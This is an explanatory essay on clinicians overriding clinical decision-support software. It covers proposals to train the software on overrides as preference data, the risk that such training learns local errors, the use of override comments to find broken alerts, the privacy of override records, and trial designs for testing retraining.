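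*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an ethics paper, argues that patients should reason with the doctor about the software's output as well as state their preferences. A patient who asks why the software recommends a full dose gives the doctor a reason to check whether she can justify that dose. The paper also warns that software predicting opioid misuse can lead doctors to disbelieve patients who need pain relief. In such a disagreement, the doctor should treat the patient's account as evidence, not merely as a preference.

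Predictions can help Dr Parker tell whether a dispute is about evidence or values. Suppose, with invented numbers, PE-TER predicts that among 100 such patients the full dose would prevent three dangerous clots and cause four serious bleeds. If she expects ten bleeds, she disputes the prediction, and a bleeding specialist might settle it. If she accepts the numbers, the full dose is worthwhile only if a clot is more than a third worse than a bleed. Neither she nor the specialist can judge that without asking the patient. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both plans can count as cautious, since one guards against clots and the other against bleeding.

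### How an override could become training data

Resolving a disagreement well helps one patient, but *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using the record to improve the system's later recommendations. The paper adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer.

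Their main example is a patient with heart failure. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission, but the primary care clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The software stores the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's identity, what she did and how her organisation is paid. It later adds what happened to the patient.

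The override then becomes a preference pair: for this patient, the clinician preferred referral to the drug. If she had changed only the dose, the pair would also show that the recommendation was nearly right and in which direction it was off. From many pairs, a reward model learns to give each treatment a score, *R*, for each kind of patient. Leaving out the patient and payment terms, the chance that a clinician prefers her own choice *a* to the recommendation *r* is

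P(*a* preferred to *r*) = σ(β × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices in the record.

Singh and colleagues make β depend on the clinician's skill. They set β = β₀ + β₁κ, where κ rates how capable the clinician is in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. If β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2 and one treatment scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that a clinician rated 0.9 will choose the higher-scoring treatment 91 percent of the time, and one rated 0.2 will choose it 71 percent of the time. A skilled clinician's choice is therefore stronger evidence about the scores.

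Singh and colleagues use an example of three clinicians to explain why software that learns from clinicians' responses should not weight them all equally. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and accepts the recommended drug. A nurse practitioner two years out of training refers the patient instead because he has never started the drug on his own. A third clinician accepts the drug, as she accepts 95 percent of all recommendations. Only the internist's response is good evidence about the drug. If most clinicians were like the nurse practitioner, ordinary training would teach the software to stop recommending a correct but unfamiliar treatment, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Their system would give his override less weight and offer him a checklist and a dosing schedule.

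The system would also sort overrides by cause, and each cause would have a different effect:

- If the clinician knew something that wasn't in the record, developers would add it to the inputs.
- If she had the same information and judged it differently, the treatment scores would change.
- If she lacked time or staff, the system would leave the override out of training.
- If a local protocol required something else, the system would store the protocol.
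- If she lacked the skill or confidence, her rating would change and she might get support.

Clinicians would not have to label their overrides, so the software would infer the cause of each one from the clinician's past behaviour, what they ordered instead and any reason they gave.

It would estimate skill in a similar way, holding the treatment scores fixed and rating each clinician by how well they predict her choices. It would then hold the ratings fixed, update the scores and repeat. This is circular, so a model that has learned an error will give a low rating to a clinician who keeps catching it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose an outside check. If the treatments the trained model scores highest are associated with worse outcomes in cases kept out of training, developers would reject the model and start again.

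The paper presents a framework but no test results. Its numbers are illustrations or rough operating estimates, and it describes validation as "underway". Singh works at Altitude, where the framework grew out of a single live deployment. The paper argues that a platform gains a compounding advantage by recording overrides from its first day. Altitude already records them, so it presumably benefits from this conclusion.

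### What an override does not reveal

Many overrides don't express a preference for another treatment. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that the blood-pressure alert for kidney patients fired 1,243 times and clinicians overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They said they would order a different dose in only 11. A system that turned every override into a preference pair would learn that clinicians preferred no drug, when most had only put off the decision. Singh and colleagues propose that the software track what each clinician did next, which would help if the clinician acted soon and in the same record.

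Other overrides come from alert fatigue, which can turn overriding into a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes. Overrides made because of a drug shortage can also look like a preference, and software that learns to recommend the substitute may keep recommending it after the shortage ends. If doctors treat one ethnic group's pain less readily than another's, software trained on their overrides can reproduce the difference. Singh and colleagues admit that their framework has no safeguard against this yet.

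Seniority does not reliably show who is right. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, residents overrode 64 percent of alerts and faculty 56 percent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but override rates alone can't show whose decisions were better.

Outcomes are only of limited help in judging a disagreement, because nobody sees what the rejected treatment would have done. If the heart failure patient is admitted to hospital while waiting for the cardiologist, the drug might have prevented the admission or made no difference. Singh and colleagues propose comparing similar patients who received different treatments, adjusting statistically for how sick they were, but the Nashville heparin trial shows how such a comparison can still mislead.

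These problems can combine. Suppose a clinic sees 100 people a year who have an irregular heartbeat and have recently fallen. The software recommends an anticoagulant for all of them, which is the right advice for 90. A respected senior doctor has taught her colleagues never to prescribe it after a fall, and most of them follow her. They override the software's advice for 70 patients. The advice was wrong for 10 of these patients, but the drug would have helped the other 60.

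| | Before training on overrides | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom the software recommends the drug | 100 | 0 |
| Override rate | 70 percent | 0 percent |
| Patients who miss a drug they need | 60 | 90 |

The software has learned the clinic's mistake, so the 30 patients who used to get the right treatment no longer do. The clinic's managers might well be pleased because nobody overrides the advice any more.

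Weighting by skill could make this worse. The senior doctor's overrides would probably count most, while the few colleagues who prescribed the drug would look less skilled because the model could no longer predict what they did. Once the software stops recommending the drug, nobody can accept the recommendation, so the record gains no further evidence that it was right. The outcome check might catch the error if the clinic learned of its patients' strokes, but another hospital may have treated those patients. Singh and colleagues describe both dangers and suggest comparing the model with outside guidelines and occasionally showing recommendations it has learned to suppress.

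### Using override reasons to repair alerts

There is better evidence for a more modest use of the record, which is reading the reasons for overrides to find broken alerts. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that this began by accident at Partners HealthCare in Boston, when a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed that some comments seemed odd. Reading such comments uncovered five malfunctions.

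Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then examined every alert rule with at least ten override comments. Extract Systems' *Identifying Broken Clinical Decision Support Alerts Using Natural Language Processing*, a software vendor's summary of the study, gives the results for these 120 rules:

| Condition of the rule | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Broken | 62 |
| Working, but could be improved | 13 |
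| Not broken | 45 |

The 75 rules that needed attention made up 26.6 percent of the rules in the record system. Aaron and colleagues call this a lower bound, because clinicians may never comment on some broken alerts.

The researchers also tested ways to decide which rules to check first. A simple text classifier worked best, and a list of words typical of irritated users did well with less effort. Ranking rules by how often people commented on them was worse than choosing at random. A hospital should therefore give more weight to the content of clinicians' comments than to their number. According to Extract Systems, Partners now reviews the comments every day.

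Counts are still useful for finding where most overrides come from. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides over six months. One of the 11 reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient took at home. Staff overrode it 99 percent of the time, partly because it fired if a physician opened the list of those medicines before the pharmacist had finished with it.

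Another alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. Overrides of it rose suddenly, and the counts could not explain why. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic. Interviews with clinical staff and managers linked the rise to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19. Software that trained itself on those overrides might have learned that isolation mattered less, when in fact the hospital's policy had changed.

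At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Liu, McCoy and colleagues used a language model to summarise a year of comments on overridden alerts (*Why do users override alerts?*, 2024). In a related project, the researchers applied machine learning to clinicians' responses to alerts. *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (VUMC News, 2024) reports that some dismissals pointed to problems with workflow, education or staffing. Rewriting the alerts would not have solved those problems.

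Some comments need a quick reply from a colleague. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that clinicians sometimes gave a reason that left the matter to someone else, although other users often can't see these reasons. A doctor may expect the pharmacist to monitor the patient when the pharmacist doesn't know this. The software should send such a reason to the person named in it.

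These repairs are safer than automatic training because someone investigates before changing anything. They are easier to make in rule-based systems than in learned models, because staff can rewrite the rules themselves. If nurses keep writing that a learned sepsis alert ignores leukaemia, the hospital may have to switch it off for patients with leukaemia until the developer has retrained and tested it.

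### Records that clinicians can trust

Detailed records also make it easier to monitor clinicians. Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that would show supervisors which clinicians have gaps in which areas, so that they can offer training. A manager could also use it to discipline clinicians. The ratings partly measure how closely a clinician's choices match the model's, so a nurse who was right to reject many sepsis alerts might appear incompetent.

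A clinician who fears this may follow bad advice or always record the safest-sounding reason for an override, which makes the record useless for fixing problems. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would prohibit sharing override data that could identify a professional. But if a hospital removed every link to individuals, it couldn't tell whether 50 overrides came from 50 doctors or from one doctor's habit.

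| Who sees the data | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors, with names | Training for individuals | Clinicians may hide their real reasons |
| Analysts, with a code for each clinician | Separating one person's habit from a shared problem | On a small ward, shift times can reveal who it was |
| Managers, with totals for each alert | Finding alerts that nearly everyone rejects | The totals hide differences between clinicians |
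| Each clinician, with her own record | Noticing her own habits | She may ignore what she sees |

A hospital could combine the last three arrangements. Analysts outside the clinicians' chain of command would see codes instead of names and give managers only totals, while each clinician could see her own overrides next to the average for her ward. Her reason for each override would stay in the patient's record, where the staff treating him need it. If the analysts found a pattern that endangered patients, a panel of clinicians could review the cases and decide whether to identify the clinician involved. Courts could still obtain the records in a malpractice case, so the hospital shouldn't promise complete secrecy. Nobody seems to have tested which of these arrangements leads clinicians to give the most honest reasons.

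### How to find out whether learning from overrides helps patients

Researchers could compare two versions of the same software, one retrained on overrides and the other unchanged. Both would run on every patient, but the trial would include only patients for whom their advice differed. The researchers would randomly choose which version's advice the doctor saw, and the doctor could still override it. They would then compare deaths, hospital admissions and side effects, including those recorded at other hospitals. They could not use the override rate to measure success, because in the invented clinic it fell to zero while care got worse.

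A third group should get a version that staff have repaired after reading the override reasons. If that version did as well as the retrained one, hospitals would have little reason to accept the risks of automatic training.

To detect the same difference as the proposed trial of disagreements between doctors and software, this trial would also need about 3,200 people in each group. If the original and retrained versions disagree about one patient in 20, the software would have to process about 128,000 patients to compare just those two versions. Only a large hospital network could do that quickly. The result would apply only to the rounds of retraining the trial covered, because each new round can introduce another local mistake.

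Before involving any patients, developers can run a cheaper test by giving the retrained software past cases in which independent experts agree on the right treatment but local clinicians often choose another. If the software now makes the clinicians' mistakes, it isn't ready for a trial.
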